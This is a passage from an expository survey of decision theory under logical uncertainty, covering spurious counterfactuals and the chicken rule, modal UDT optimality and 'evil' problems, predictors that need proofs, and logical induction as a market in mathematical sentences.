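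The chicken rule can also work when the proof search is limited. An agent can go through proofs from shortest to longest and stop when it finds a proof of an action's payoff. If it first finds a proof that it won't take the action, it takes the action at once. So if PA is consistent, any proof that the agent won't take the action must be longer than the ordinary proof of the action's payoff.

### Other accounts of what would happen

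These repairs all keep "if the agent takes this action, this outcome results" as an ordinary logical implication. Another approach is to look for a better account of what would happen if the agent took an action. An early conjecture from a MIRI workshop was that real consequences of an action have short proofs and spurious ones have long proofs.

*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a case where the opposite is true. Action 2 yields a utility of 5, and action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't. The agent takes action 1 only if it finds a proof, within n characters, that doing so yields 10. Since PA is consistent, action 1 would intuitively yield 10. But PA has a short proof that action 1 would yield 0, and the length of this proof grows only with the logarithm of n. Any proof that action 1 would yield 10 must be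 longer than n characters, since otherwise the agent would find it and take action 1.

The short proof assumes that the agent took action 1 and infers that its search must have succeeded. The post calls this reasoning "causally backwards", because the search determines the action. Fallenstein's problem involves a similar inference, from taking action 1 to the proof that must have prompted it. When people ask what would happen if they acted differently, they usually hold the past fixed and consider only the effects of the act.

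*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tried to save the conjecture by assuming that PA is consistent before comparing proof lengths. This seemed to give the right answer in the case above, because the proof of 10 now only requires inspecting U's code, while the proof of 0 has to use Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. However, an update to the post reports a counterexample to the new version too. *Counterfactual Induction* later built proof lengths into a variant of logical induction, which required replacing probability distributions with a more general kind of valuation.

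*A possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* gives a more direct repair, in which the agent proves things about a substitute for itself. To evaluate taking 10, the agent imagines a substitute that takes 10 in this situation and otherwise behaves as the agent does, then proves what the universe would return if it ran the substitute. The substitute's choice is fixed in its code, so the agent doesn't have to assume anything about its own choice. The argument from Löb's theorem therefore no longer applies, and the agent takes 10.

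One commenter objected that this is "basically CDT" (causal decision theory), because a causal theorist also fixes the choice by hand. The post's author concedes a failure of this kind in the Prisoner's Dilemma between programs that can read each other's code. The opponent cooperates only if its cooperation causes the other program to cooperate. A substitute that always cooperates doesn't meet this condition, so the opponent defects against it, and the agent concludes that it should defect too. The author replied to the commenter that the aim was only to get the simplest decisions right.

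How far the objection applies depends on how the universe is written. If the universe in Newcomb's problem calls the same program to fill the boxes and to make the choice, the substitute replaces both calls, and the agent takes one box. If the predictor has its own separate copy of the agent, the substitute replaces only the chooser, and the agent takes both. Benson-Tilsen acknowledges that asking about substitute policies would give correct payoffs in problems where only the action matters. But an agent that uses substitutes needs someone to mark its copies, whereas the proof-based rule was meant for agents that can recognize them by deduction.

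## What happens when the needed fact cannot be proved

A proof-based agent can go wrong because of missing proofs as well as misleading ones. When it checks whether an action leads to an outcome, the result is either "proved" or "not proved". The agent treats all unproved statements alike, whether they are almost certainly true, almost certainly false, or somewhere in between.

Suppose an agent must take one of two free tickets. Ticket 1 pays 10 units if the googolth digit of pi and the digit after it are both 0. Ticket 2 pays 10 units otherwise. Someone who can't compute the digits should give "both 0" a probability of about 1/100, which makes ticket 1 worth about 0.1 units on average and ticket 2 about 9.9. An agent that relies only on proofs a real computer could find can't prove what either ticket pays, so it takes its default action. If the default is the first action on its list, it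 takes ticket 1, even though ticket 2 is about 99 times as likely to pay.

If there is also a third ticket that pays 0.01 whatever the digits are, the agent takes that ticket because it can prove what the ticket pays. It would do so even if ticket 2 paid a million units.

An unlimited search would settle the digits of pi, but some facts have no proof in PA of any length. Let A be true if the agent takes action 1 and false if it takes action 2, and let C be the statement "PA is consistent". The problem is:

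Good ↔ (A ↔ C)

Action 1 leads to the good outcome if PA is consistent, and action 2 does if it isn't. PA is consistent, so action 1 is right. But PA can't prove that it is consistent, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, and it can't prove that it is inconsistent, because that is false. From this equation alone, PA therefore proves nothing about where either action leads. An agent that reasons only from the equation takes its default action, so it gets the good outcome only if its programmer happened to make action 1 the default.

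An agent that also reasons about its own code can prove a little more. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, so the agent's first check would succeed and it would take whichever action it checks first. PA can verify this. Suppose the agent checks action 2 first. Then PA proves that if the agent takes action 1, PA is consistent and the agent gets the good outcome. The agent finds this proof and chooses correctly. If it checks action 1 first, PA instead proves that if the agent takes action 2, PA is consistent and the agent gets the bad outcome. The agent finds no proof of anything better, so it acts on this proof and takes action 2.

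### Fair problems

Some failures don't count against a decision rule. If a problem pays only agents written in Python, the losers have not necessarily chosen badly. Fallenstein therefore looked at problems in which the outcome depends only on what the agent does, so that any two agents that take the same action get the same outcome. Such a problem is extensional, or "fair". Let a and b stand for the actions of two agents, and P(a) and P(b) for the outcomes they get. The problem is provably extensional if provability logic proves

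(a ↔ b) → (P(a) ↔ P(b))

A problem always passes this test if the agent's action appears in its equations only outside □. In terms of programs, the universe program may run the agent any number of times, but it may not use proofs about the agent. Both chocolate offers and Newcomb's problem pass, since Newcomb's predictor in effect runs the agent. The consistency problem also passes, because its equation uses provability only to state that PA is consistent.

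Actions inside □ cause trouble because PA may prove only one of two true sentences. Suppose one agent's sentence A is "1 = 1" and another's is "PA is consistent". Both sentences are true, so both agents take action 1, but PA proves this only about the first agent. A problem that rewards an agent if PA proves that it takes action 1 would therefore reward only the first. The earlier problem, in which action 1 is best unless PA rules it out, depends on provability in the same way, so it doesn't count as fair.

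### Problems built to defeat a chosen theory

No decision theory does best on every fair problem. *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* (Skalse, 2021) describes how to build, for any decision theory XDT, a problem that defeats it. The agent may take one of two boxes. The transparent box holds $1,000. The opaque box is empty if XDT permits taking it and holds $2,000 otherwise. The agent knows all this.

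If XDT allows only the transparent box, its followers get $1,000 and anyone who takes the opaque box gets $2,000. If XDT allows only the opaque box, its followers get nothing and anyone who takes the transparent box gets $1,000. If XDT allows either, the opaque box is empty, so an agent that always takes the transparent box does at least as well as any follower of XDT, and better than those who sometimes take the opaque one.

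Fallenstein built similar problems, called "evil" problems, in provability logic. Each is defined using the action that a chosen theory would take in that same problem. An agent that takes this action gets the second-best outcome, and an agent that takes any other action gets the best. The definition is circular, but the fixed point theorem guarantees that the theory has a definite action. The problem is fair because the actual agent's action appears outside □. The chosen theory therefore gets the second-best outcome, while a program that always takes some other action gets the best.

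Skalse finds no obvious principle that would exclude such problems as unfair. An agent can win, and its winnings depend only on the box it takes. Whoever fills the boxes needs to know what XDT recommends, but not which theory the agent follows. Every agent also faces the same boxes with the same contents, so causal decision theorists can't argue that the winners had better options, as they sometimes do about one-boxers in Newcomb's problem.

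Another reply is that followers of different theories don't face the same problem, because they know different things about themselves and so have different beliefs when they choose. Skalse thinks this reply might work, but it would also apply to Newcomb's problem. An evidential and a causal decision theorist who can each predict their own choice will disagree about what is in the opaque box, so they would face different problems too, and we could no longer say that one did better than the other.

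One can also hold that XDT is right to recommend the transparent box, since its followers get $1,000 and would get nothing if it recommended the opaque one. But then a follower of another theory, who takes the opaque box and gets $2,000, seems right too. The rational choice in a given situation would then depend on which theory one already follows, and Skalse doesn't see how to spell that out.

This last reply seems the best of the three because it separates two questions that are easy to confuse: whether a different agent would have done better, and whether this agent would have done better by acting differently. An evil problem gives the chosen theory the second-best outcome whatever the theory recommends, so changing the recommendation would not improve the outcome, though a different program can still do better. Fallenstein's theorem about the proof-based rule has to allow for evil problems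 because it compares the rule with other agents, a comparison used mainly because it is easier to analyze.

### A true axiom for every fair problem

The theorem is that for every provably extensional problem there is a true statement φ with the following property. If the proof-based rule searches for proofs in PA with φ as an extra axiom, it gets the best outcome that any agent can get in that problem. The proof is short:

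1. In a fair problem, each action has one true outcome, namely what a program that always takes that action would get. Let φ be the complete list of these outcomes.
2. Let j be the best outcome on the list, and i an action that leads to it. Every agent takes some action and gets the outcome listed for it, so no agent gets anything better than j.
3. PA with φ proves "if the agent takes action i, the outcome is j". The list gives the outcome for the program that always takes i, and because the problem is provably fair, the same outcome follows for any agent that takes i.
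4. The search therefore stops at outcome j at the latest. Suppose it stopped at a better outcome. The agent would take an action that provably leads there, and since PA and φ prove only true statements, it would actually get that outcome. Step 2 rules this out.

In the consistency problem, φ states that action 1 leads to the good outcome and action 2 to the bad one. This is equivalent to "PA is consistent", the fact the agent lacked. With φ as an axiom, the agent immediately proves that action 1 leads to the good outcome and takes it.

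The theorem shows that, on fair problems, the rule makes full use of the relevant facts once they are supplied as an axiom. But someone has to supply that axiom, and anyone who can list the true outcome of every action already knows which action is best. A false list could lead the same agent to the worst outcome.

The theorem is compatible with evil problems because φ can differ from one problem to the next. The rule with any particular φ is itself a decision theory, so it has its own evil problem, for which it would need another axiom.

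### From tailored axioms to consistency axioms

*Improving the modal UDT optimality result* proves a stronger version, which Paul Christiano suggested. On any fair problem, the proof-based rule does at least as well as any rival decision theory, provided the rule's axioms let it prove which action the rival takes and what outcome the rival gets. Because the problem is fair, the rule can then prove that taking the same action would give it the same outcome. Its search stops there, unless it has already found a proof for an outcome at least as good.

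This version requires less than a list of every action's outcome. It also suggests a milder reading of evil problems. The winning rival succeeds by taking an action that the proof-based rule doesn't take, and a version of the rule that could prove what the original rule does would match the rival.

Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff then showed that adding a strong enough statement of consistency is enough, so only the strength of the axioms has to depend on the rival or the problem. PA+1 is PA with the added axiom "PA is consistent", PA+2 is PA+1 with the added axiom "PA+1 is consistent", and so on. In the staged evaluation described earlier, "PA is consistent" is false at stage 0 and true from stage 1 on, so PA+1 rules out stage 0. PA+2 also rules out stage 1, and each further axiom rules out one more stage. Every sentence the theorem needs stops changing in truth value at some stage,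 so a strong enough consistency axiom rules out all earlier stages and makes the sentence's final value provable. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* adds that this fact was already in the work of the logician George Boolos, and that the theorem should also hold for agents with an explicit chicken rule.

The proof-based rule's own evil problem makes a good test. Suppose there are two actions and the rule, using PA alone, checks action 1 first. Evaluating its choice in stages gives:

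| Stage | Action the rule takes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 and later | 1 |

The rule actually takes action 1, so action 2 leads to the best outcome. PA+1 can't prove what the rule does because it doesn't rule out stage 1, where the rule takes action 2. PA+2 can prove it, so a second agent that uses the same rule with PA+2 proves that the first agent takes action 1, takes action 2 itself, and gets the best outcome.

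No fixed number of consistency axioms is enough for every fair problem, because the rule with any fixed number has its own evil problem. These axioms also don't obviously help with the tickets on pi. PA can already prove what the digits are, but the proof is too long for the agent to find.

An agent might try to strengthen its own axioms. *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* considers an agent that searches for proofs first in PA, then moves up one step, to PA+1, PA+2 and so on, each time a search fails. Later searches can then prove that the earlier ones failed, but this doesn't make the agent reliable. Let M be larger than the number of searches the agent makes, and suppose that one action always pays 5. The other pays 0 if PA+M proves that the agent doesn't take it, and 10 otherwise. The escalating agent takes the 5, while a program that always takes the other action gets 10. The theorem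 doesn't cover this problem, because the payoff depends on what PA+M can prove about the agent.

### Predictors that need proofs

Slepnev lists among his open questions, "What do you want other agents to prove about you?" Soares and Fallenstein also warn that PA may be too weak for the rule when other agents are searching for proofs about what it will do. The mathematician Patrick LaVictoire, with help from Herreshoff, found two very simple problems of this kind for which no extra axiom is enough:

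Problem 1: Good ↔ □A

Problem 2: Good ↔ □¬A

In the first, a predictor that reasons in PA rewards the agent if it can prove that the agent takes action 1. In the second, it rewards the agent if it can prove that the agent takes action 2. Each is easy taken alone, since a program that always takes action 1 wins the first and a program that always takes action 2 wins the second. But no modal decision theory, meaning one whose equations mention the problem only inside □, gets the good outcome in both:

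1. If PA were inconsistent, everything would be provable, and a modal theory would have no way to tell the two problems apart. It would take the same action in both. PA can verify this.
2. To win both, the theory needs PA to prove that it takes action 1 in the first problem and action 2 in the second. PA would then prove that its actions differ.
3. Together with step 1, this would give a proof in PA that PA is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, a consistent PA has no such proof.

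A theory may well take action 1 in the first problem and action 2 in the second and still lose one of them, because the predictor can't prove both facts. Adding axioms to the agent's own search doesn't change what the predictor can prove. Unlike an evil problem, which harms only the theory it targets, these two problems refer to no particular theory, and every theory loses at least one of them.

Having the predictor use PA+100 in place of PA does not make the pair winnable, at least for modal theories, although a comment on *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* suggests that it does. The same argument applies to PA+100. If PA+100 were inconsistent, the predictor would prove everything, and both problems would have the good outcome whatever the agent did. A modal theory would then be unable to tell them apart and would act the same way in both. Winning both would require PA+100 to prove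 that the theory's actions differ, and PA+100 would then prove its own consistency.

### Proving a lower bound

The agents above look for proofs of exact outcomes. Demski proposed taking the earlier idea of searching for proven minimums within a time limit and applying it to expected utility. The agent would take the action with the highest proven lower bound on expected utility.

Accepting lower bounds helps with some problems. Suppose one action yields a utility of 2, and another yields the result of a calculation that is too long to finish but easily shown to lie between 3 and 5. An agent that needs an exact utility can prove one only for the first action, so it chooses that action. An agent that accepts lower bounds can prove that the second action yields at least 3, so it chooses the second. The proposal also handles ordinary chance if the description of the universe includes the probabilities.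 If a fair coin decides between utilities of 0 and 10, the expected utility is a sum the agent can compute, and PA proves that it equals 5.

The lower bound is much less useful for the far digits of pi. The digits aren't random, and PA has no axiom that gives them probabilities, so in PA the expected payoff of ticket 2 is its actual payoff, either 0 or 10. The best lower bound the agent can prove within its limits is 0. The third ticket has a proven payoff of 0.01, so the agent takes it, as before. In effect, the agent assumes the worst about every mathematical fact it can't prove, even when the odds are 99 to 1 in its favor.

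One could give the agent an extra premise, such as "the probability that both digits are 0 is 1/100". The agent could then prove that ticket 2 has an expected payoff of 9.9 and would choose it. But the premise would have to come from outside the proof search, and Demski acknowledged that the proposal did not use the methods for logical uncertainty being discussed at the time.

A comment on *A closer look at modal bargaining agents* sketches another version, which its author had not yet tried. The agent goes through a list of actions and payoffs. It takes an action if PA proves both that "the payoff is at least this much" is provable at one level and that it isn't provable at the level below. The second requirement is a serious obstacle. An inconsistent PA would prove everything, so a proof in PA that some statement is unprovable would also prove PA's consistency. A consistent PA cannot prove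 its own consistency, so the agent would never find the proof it needs.

Later work has tended to drop the requirement of proof. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies when an agent will keep its own properties over time, for instance when it could modify itself. Earlier research on this question used agents that had to prove that their actions met some criterion, and Löb's theorem posed serious obstacles to that approach. The paper instead uses agents that maximize expected utility, including agents based on several versions of updateless decision theory. Such an agent can weigh ticket 1 against ticket 2 without working out the digits, but only if it has some principled way to arrive at the 1/100.

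## Assigning probabilities to mathematical statements

A coherent agent that is certain of PA must give probability 1 to the true value of every digit of pi. It therefore can't arrive at 1/100 for two zeros in the obvious way, by giving each zero a probability of 1/10 and multiplying. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, note that such an agent must be as sure of the 87,653rd digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2.

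A coherent agent that is certain of a theory's axioms can be unsure only about sentences that the theory neither proves nor refutes. Yuan cites a theorem, probably due to the logician Haim Gaifman, that an agent giving every axiom probability 1 is coherent exactly when its probabilities come from a distribution over the theory's models, which are the structures in which all the axioms hold. Peano arithmetic (PA) has many models, because its axioms don't exclude structures with extra, "nonstandard" numbers. These models disagree about sentences that PA can neither prove nor refute, such as "PA is consistent", so a coherent agent may be unsure about those. The models all agree about every digit of pi, so the agent must be certain of each digit.

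### Weaker rules for limited reasoners

Mathematicians often treat one mathematical fact as evidence for another, which a coherent agent never needs to do. The philosopher David Corfield gives an example in the discussion of Yuan's post. You have worked out a formula for the curved surface of a cone with its tip cut off, and you are 50 percent sure it is right. A friend points out that if the height is zero, the formula gives the correct area of a flat ring. A correct formula would certainly pass this test. If you had thought there was a 10 percent chance that the formula was wrong and would pass anyway, your confidence should rise to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or about 83 percent. You already knew the area of a ring, so you learned only what your own formula implies, which a coherent agent would have known from the start.

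The statistician I. J. Good saw by 1950 that coherence requires logical omniscience, and he proposed a weaker condition for limited reasoners. Hacking proposed another in 1967. One weaker rule lets an agent give A a higher probability than B, even though A implies B, until it has proved the implication. The agent may keep its probability of 1/10 for "7" until it computes the digit. Garrabrant and colleagues object that this doesn't settle what the probability should be before the proof. An agent that gave "7" a probability of 99 percent for no reason would also satisfy the rule.

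The usual argument for coherence also needs weakening. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti defended the rules of probability with "Dutch books", sets of bets that an incoherent agent will accept even though it is certain to lose money on them. The philosopher Ellery Eells pointed out in 1990 that, in mathematics, a bookie needs to know only one logical fact that the agent doesn't to make a Dutch book. Suppose an agent will buy or sell, for 10 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if a certain digit is 7. A bookie who has computed the digit buys the ticket if it is 7 and sells it if it isn't. The agent loses 90 cents in the first case and 10 cents in the second, and both losses were certain from the start.

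Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, discuss two existing replies to Savage's complaint about remote digits of pi. The first relaxes the requirement that the statements with probabilities form a logically closed set, so an agent can have probabilities for A and for B but none for "A and B". This doesn't seem to help with the ticket, because the bookie's bet involves only one statement. The second uses Good's "Statistician's Stooge", an assistant who keeps some of the evidence from the statistician. For example, the agent could pretend to know only that the ticket concerns some digit from a long list. A probability of 1/10 would then be coherent, but ignoring which digit it is violates the principle of total evidence, which requires using everything one knows.

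Seidenfeld and colleagues propose accepting some incoherence and measuring it. The rate of incoherence is, roughly, the guaranteed loss relative to the size of the bets. An agent can therefore become less incoherent by calculating, without ever becoming fully coherent. But an agent that can't compute the digit can't compute its rate of incoherence on the ticket either, since the loss is nine times as large if the digit is 7 as it is otherwise.

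Some attractive requirements are incompatible. Gaifman wanted confidence in a general claim, such as "every number has property F", to approach certainty as a reasoner confirms more and more of its instances. It also seems reasonable to avoid probabilities of 0 and 1 for statements that have no proof or disproof. In 2013, Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed that no computable procedure can approach beliefs that meet both requirements and a very weak form of coherence.

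### A theory built from random axioms

One way to get a definite probability for every sentence is to build a theory at random. Demski proposed a prior (a set of starting probabilities) of this kind in 2012. In its simplest form, it works like this:

1. Start with an empty theory, which has the rules of logic but no axioms.
2. Draw a sentence at random, with shorter sentences more likely.
3. If the sentence is consistent with the theory so far, add it as an axiom. If not, discard it.
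4. Repeat forever.

The probability of a sentence is the chance that it ends up in the theory. The procedure draws every sentence sooner or later, and it rejects a sentence only when the theory already implies the negation. So each run produces a consistent theory that settles every question, and the probabilities are coherent. PA has infinitely many axioms, and drawing them one at a time might never collect them all, but the procedure can instead draw short programs that each list a whole set of axioms. PA then has a positive probability, so one can condition on it.

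No program can carry out step 3, because no program can decide for every sentence whether it is consistent with a given theory. A program can approximate the prior by accepting sentences provisionally and removing them when it finds a contradiction. With more time, these approximations converge to the exact probabilities.

The exact probabilities don't help with digits of pi. Once PA is in the theory, the procedure rejects any sentence that gives a digit the wrong value, so the true value has probability 1. An approximation may give "the googolth digit is 7" an intermediate probability for a long time, but there is no reason to expect that probability to be near 1/10. It depends on details such as how long the sentences are and which contradictions the program has found so far.

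### A market in mathematical sentences

Logical induction assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before they are proved or disproved. Garrabrant and colleagues treat these probabilities as prices. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and anyone may buy or sell shares at the current price. If a share in "the googolth digit of pi is 7" costs 10 cents on some day, the statement's probability that day is 10 percent.

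A *deductive process* is a program that produces a growing list of proved sentences. In the standard example, the list for day n contains every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters. Another example is a community of mathematicians who submit computer-checked proofs to a shared database. In a market based on such a database, a share in a conjecture would be worth $1 from the day the database accepted a proof of it. A theory of logical uncertainty has to determine the share's price before that day.

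A *trader* is a program that sets how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell each day. Its orders may depend on all prices so far, including the current day's, but must vary continuously with them, so a tiny change in price can't cause a jump in an order. An *efficient* trader computes its strategy for day n in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

To judge a trader's success before all the proofs are known, Garrabrant and colleagues consider every "world", or way of labelling every sentence true or false. A world is plausible on day n if it agrees with everything on that day's list and respects the meanings of "and", "or" and "not". A plausible world may give the googolth digit the wrong value until the deductive process rules that out. The trader's net worth in a world is its cash, which may be negative, plus the value of its shares there. A trader *exploits* the market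 if its net worth, across all days and all the worlds plausible on each day, has a lower bound but no upper bound.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is always 50 cents. A trader buys one share a day, and the deductive process proves the sentence on day 100. By then, the trader has risked at most $50. Every later share costs 50 cents and is certain to be worth $1. The trader's profit has no limit, so it exploits the market.

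A trader can also profit from sentences that never get a proof. Suppose PA proves "A or B" but neither A nor B. A trader that buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents spends $5. At least one of the two sentences is true in every world that is still plausible after PA proves "A or B", so together the shares are worth at least $10.

The *logical induction criterion* is that no efficient trader exploits the market. A *logical inductor* is any computable sequence of prices that meets it. The criterion weakens the requirement that nobody can make a Dutch book against the agent. A trader with the googolth digit written into its program can make some money from that digit, but not an unlimited amount at limited risk. To exploit the market, it would need a pattern it can use repeatedly.

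### Finding each day's prices

A market that meets the criterion must resist infinitely many traders at once. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can compute prices for such a market by combining all the traders into one.

The program first lists every efficient trader by pairing every possible program with every possible time limit of the right kind and ignoring any program that runs over its limit. For each trader, it creates versions with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and scales down their trades so that a version with a budget of b dollars can't lose more than b dollars in any plausible world. It then adds all these versions into a "trading firm". The k-th trader starts on day k, and its version with budget b has weight 2^(−k−b). With these weights, the firm can never lose more than $2. If any efficient trader exploited the market, one of its versions would make an unlimited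 profit. A fixed fraction of that profit is still unlimited, so the firm would exploit the market too.

It is therefore enough to find prices at which the firm can't profit, even though its orders depend on those prices. For example, at a price of p dollars, the firm might buy 1 − 10p shares in "the googolth digit of pi is 7", where a negative number means selling. We adjust the price by adding this number to it, keeping the result between 0 and 1. At 5 cents, the firm would buy half a share, so the price goes up. At 15 cents, it would sell half a share, so the price goes down. At 10 cents, it doesn't trade, so this price is a *fixed point*, meaning that the adjustment leaves it unchanged.

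The real firm may trade many shares on the same day, and its order for one may depend on the prices of the others. Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees that any continuous rule for adjusting finitely many prices between 0 and 1 leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the firm buys a share only if it costs $1 and sells one only if it costs nothing, and neither trade can make a profit in any world. If traders could react discontinuously, for example by buying one share below 10 cents and selling one at 10 cents or above, there might be no such set of prices.

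The prices at the exact fixed point may not be fractions, so the program searches lists of fractional prices until it finds one at which the firm's trades on day n gain at most 2^(−n) dollars in every world. The firm's total gain over all days is then at most ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + ... = 1 dollar. Since the firm doesn't exploit the market, no efficient trader does.

### Digits of pi at ten cents each

The googolth digit belongs to a sequence. Let S₁ be "the 10th digit of pi is 7", S₂ "the 100th digit is 7", and in general Sₙ "the 10ⁿ-th digit is 7", so that S₁₀₀ is about the googolth digit. The sentences are easy to write down, but the time needed to find the digits by known methods grows exponentially with n. (Garrabrant and colleagues use places that grow much faster still.)

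Suppose a tenth of these digits are 7, but the price of Sₙ on day n is repeatedly 5 cents. A trader could buy at that price and make an average profit of 5 cents a share. It would wait for the deductive process to settle each share before buying another, because its possible losses would otherwise grow without limit. Proofs may take an extremely long time, but the market runs forever, so the trader's profit has no limit. If the price were too high, a similar trader could sell. The price of Sₙ on day n in a logical inductor must therefore approach 10 cents as n increases.

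This conclusion assumes that the digits of pi at these places are *pseudorandom* for efficient traders. This means that however such a trader picks out infinitely many of the sentences, even by using the market's prices, a tenth of those it picks are true in the long run. The theorem doesn't prove this about pi. When Yuan wrote, nobody had proved even that each digit from 0 to 9 makes up a tenth of pi's digits. If there were a quick way to predict these digits, traders could use it and the prices would reflect it.

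The price of any particular sentence stays near 10 cents only temporarily. Once the deductive process has found the digit, a trader can profit from any price that stays away from the true value, so the price of S₁₀₀ eventually approaches $1 or $0. The same method gives the odds for the two free tickets. If the sentences "the 10ⁿ-th digit and the next one are both 0" are also pseudorandom, and a hundredth of them are true, the price of the n-th sentence on day n approaches 1 cent.

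### Learning patterns before the proofs arrive

Most of the other theorems have a similar proof. If the prices went wrong in a certain way forever, an efficient trader could exploit the mistake.

| Mistake in the prices | Trade that exploits it |
|---|---|
| The price of a sentence swings forever between 40 and 60 cents | Buy one share at 40 cents, sell it at 60, repeat |
| A proved sentence stays at 90 cents | Buy a share every day |
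| The ten possible values of a digit keep costing 90 cents in total | Buy one share of each and wait for $1 |
| A sentence that PA can't settle falls toward 0 | Buy one share at 50 cents, one at 25, one at 12.5 and so on |

In the last row, the trader spends at most $1 in total but ends up with an unlimited number of shares, each worth $1 in some plausible world.

The first row shows why every price converges, which avoids the endless swings that can occur when an agent updates computable probabilities on each new proof. In the limit, the prices are coherent. Every theorem has probability 1, and sentences that PA can't settle have probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. But the random-axiom prior also has coherent limits, and even a program that gave every sentence probability 0 until it found a proof would eventually give every theorem probability 1. The results about prices before the limit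 are therefore more useful.

The most important of these is *provability induction*. Suppose a program can quickly write down one theorem for each day, however long the proofs are. Then the price of the n-th theorem on day n approaches $1 as n grows. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a very slow program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although PA can't prove this in general. For each input, PA can prove it by tracing the program's whole run, which may take far longer than n days. For large enough n, the market still prices "the output for input n is 0, 1 or 2" near $1 by day n. They compare this to G. H. Hardy's growing trust in Srinivasa Ramanujan, who often stated correct results without proofs. After checking enough of them, Hardy had good reason to believe the next one before proving it.

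The market's prices also come to reflect relations between sentences that it can't yet settle. For each input, the prices of "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" come to add up to about $1. If each group in a sequence has seven sentences, exactly three of which are true, and it is hard to tell which three, the seven prices in a group come to add up to about $3.

In the discussion of Yuan's post, Corfield asked whether this captures how mathematicians use analogy. He quoted the mathematician John Morgan's recollection that experts agreed the Poincaré conjecture was true only after William Thurston had made it part of a broader conjecture and found separate evidence for the broader one. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a co-author of *Logical Induction*, replied that a logical inductor can use some analogies. If sentences about one kind of object usually have the same truth values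 as matching sentences about another, the prices within each pair will converge, except where some efficient method can tell the two apart. Another participant doubted that many real analogies take the form of two matching lists that a program can write down quickly.

### Calibration

A forecaster is well calibrated if about 80 percent of the statements it gives a probability of 80 percent turn out to be true. Suppose Peano arithmetic can prove or disprove every sentence in a sequence, and on infinitely many days n a logical inductor gives the n-th sentence a probability of about 80 percent. If the proportion of true sentences among those converges, it converges to about 80 percent.

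The condition about settling down is necessary because many mathematical sentences can depend on the same fact. Suppose the first sentence in a sequence is true if a certain hard-to-compute digit of pi is even, the next ten are all true if a second such digit is even, the next hundred if a third is, and so on. An agent that can't predict the digits should give every sentence a probability of one half. But if the fifth digit is even, all ten thousand sentences that depend on it are true, and the agent looks badly calibrated even though each probability was reasonable.

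Garrabrant and colleagues prove a stronger result for sentences far enough apart that an efficient program can determine whether the earlier ones are true before the market prices the next. For such sentences, the average difference between price and truth value approaches zero, even if the proportion of true sentences never converges.

### Probabilities about probabilities

Because the prices are computable, some sentences in the market are about the market's own prices. If a program can quickly write down claims such as "on day n, the price of the n-th sentence is between 60 and 70 cents", the market eventually prices them near $1 when they are true and near $0 when they are false, except when the price described is very close to a boundary of the stated range.

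Self-reference can produce a paradox. With the Diagonal Lemma, one can write a sentence for each day n that is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 80 cents. A share is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents is too low and a price of 90 cents is too high. In a logical inductor, the price on day n approaches 80 cents as n increases. It gets so close that an efficient trader, whose trades can't depend on arbitrarily small differences in price, can't trade on which side of 80 cents it falls. The sentences then look about 80 percent likely to be true, which matches their price.

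In the long run, the current price of a sentence also approaches the average of its possible later prices, weighted by their current probabilities. If the market gave a high probability to the price rising from 30 to 90 cents next month, a trader could profit by buying now and selling then. This agreement between current and expected future prices gives a logical inductor a form of trust in its own later conclusions, while Löb's theorem prevents PA from proving that its own proofs are reliable.

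Its confidence in PA is more limited. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the price on day n of "PA has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) or fewer symbols" approaches $1 as n grows. But PA can neither prove nor disprove "PA is consistent", so the price of that sentence approaches a limit below $1. A logical inductor can therefore become nearly certain of every instance without becoming certain of the general claim, which violates Gaifman's requirement. The limit isn't even guaranteed to be above 50 cents, so in the earlier problem, where action 1 is right if PA is consistent and action 2 is right if it isn't, the price could favor the wrong action.

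### No guarantee for any particular day

Garrabrant and colleagues don't intend logical inductors for practical use, and they describe the runtime as "abysmal". Each day, the program simulates more traders, goes through possible lists of prices and checks the firm's profit in every relevant world. Just 50 sentences can be labelled true or false in more than a quadrillion ways. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the method to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which considers every computable hypothesis about a sequence of observations. No computer can carry out Solomonoff's method exactly, but it has been a useful standard for thinking about practical methods.

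The guarantees apply only in the long run, even with unlimited computing power. One could take a logical inductor, set every price on day 23 to 0, and still have a logical inductor, because no trader can make an unlimited profit from one bad day. The same is true of any finite number of days, so the criterion doesn't restrict early prices. On day 17, "A and B" might cost 12 cents while B alone costs 1 cent. The usual formula for conditional probability, which divides the first price by the second, would then make A 1,200 percent likely given B.

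There is also no general way to calculate how long to wait. Suppose a program could take any sentence and any margin, such as 1 cent, and compute a day after which the price must stay within that margin of $1 if the sentence is a theorem. Two searches run at once could then decide whether a given sentence is a theorem. The first looks for a proof. The second tries smaller and smaller margins, looking for a price that is below $1 by more than the margin after the day computed for that margin. If the sentence is a theorem, the first search succeeds. If it isn't, its price approaches a limit below $1, so the second search succeeds. But no program can decide whether any given sentence is a theorem of PA, so no program can compute such days.

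The theorem about pseudorandom sequences shows that the price of a ticket on two adjacent zeros approaches 1 cent as the digits get further out, but it doesn't rule out a price of 60 cents for the googolth digit and its neighbor on day 100. The criterion permits finitely many mistakes, and that price would be one of them. An agent has to choose a ticket on some day, and no theorem establishes whether the prices are good enough by then.

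A logical inductor also can't limit its computation to the question at hand. Savage wanted a theory that accounts for the time and effort thinking takes, so that an agent could work on the facts relevant to its decision and stop when the right choice became clear. The algorithm doesn't allow this, so an agent interested only in two digits of pi would have to run the whole market.

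## Choosing by expected utility under logical uncertainty

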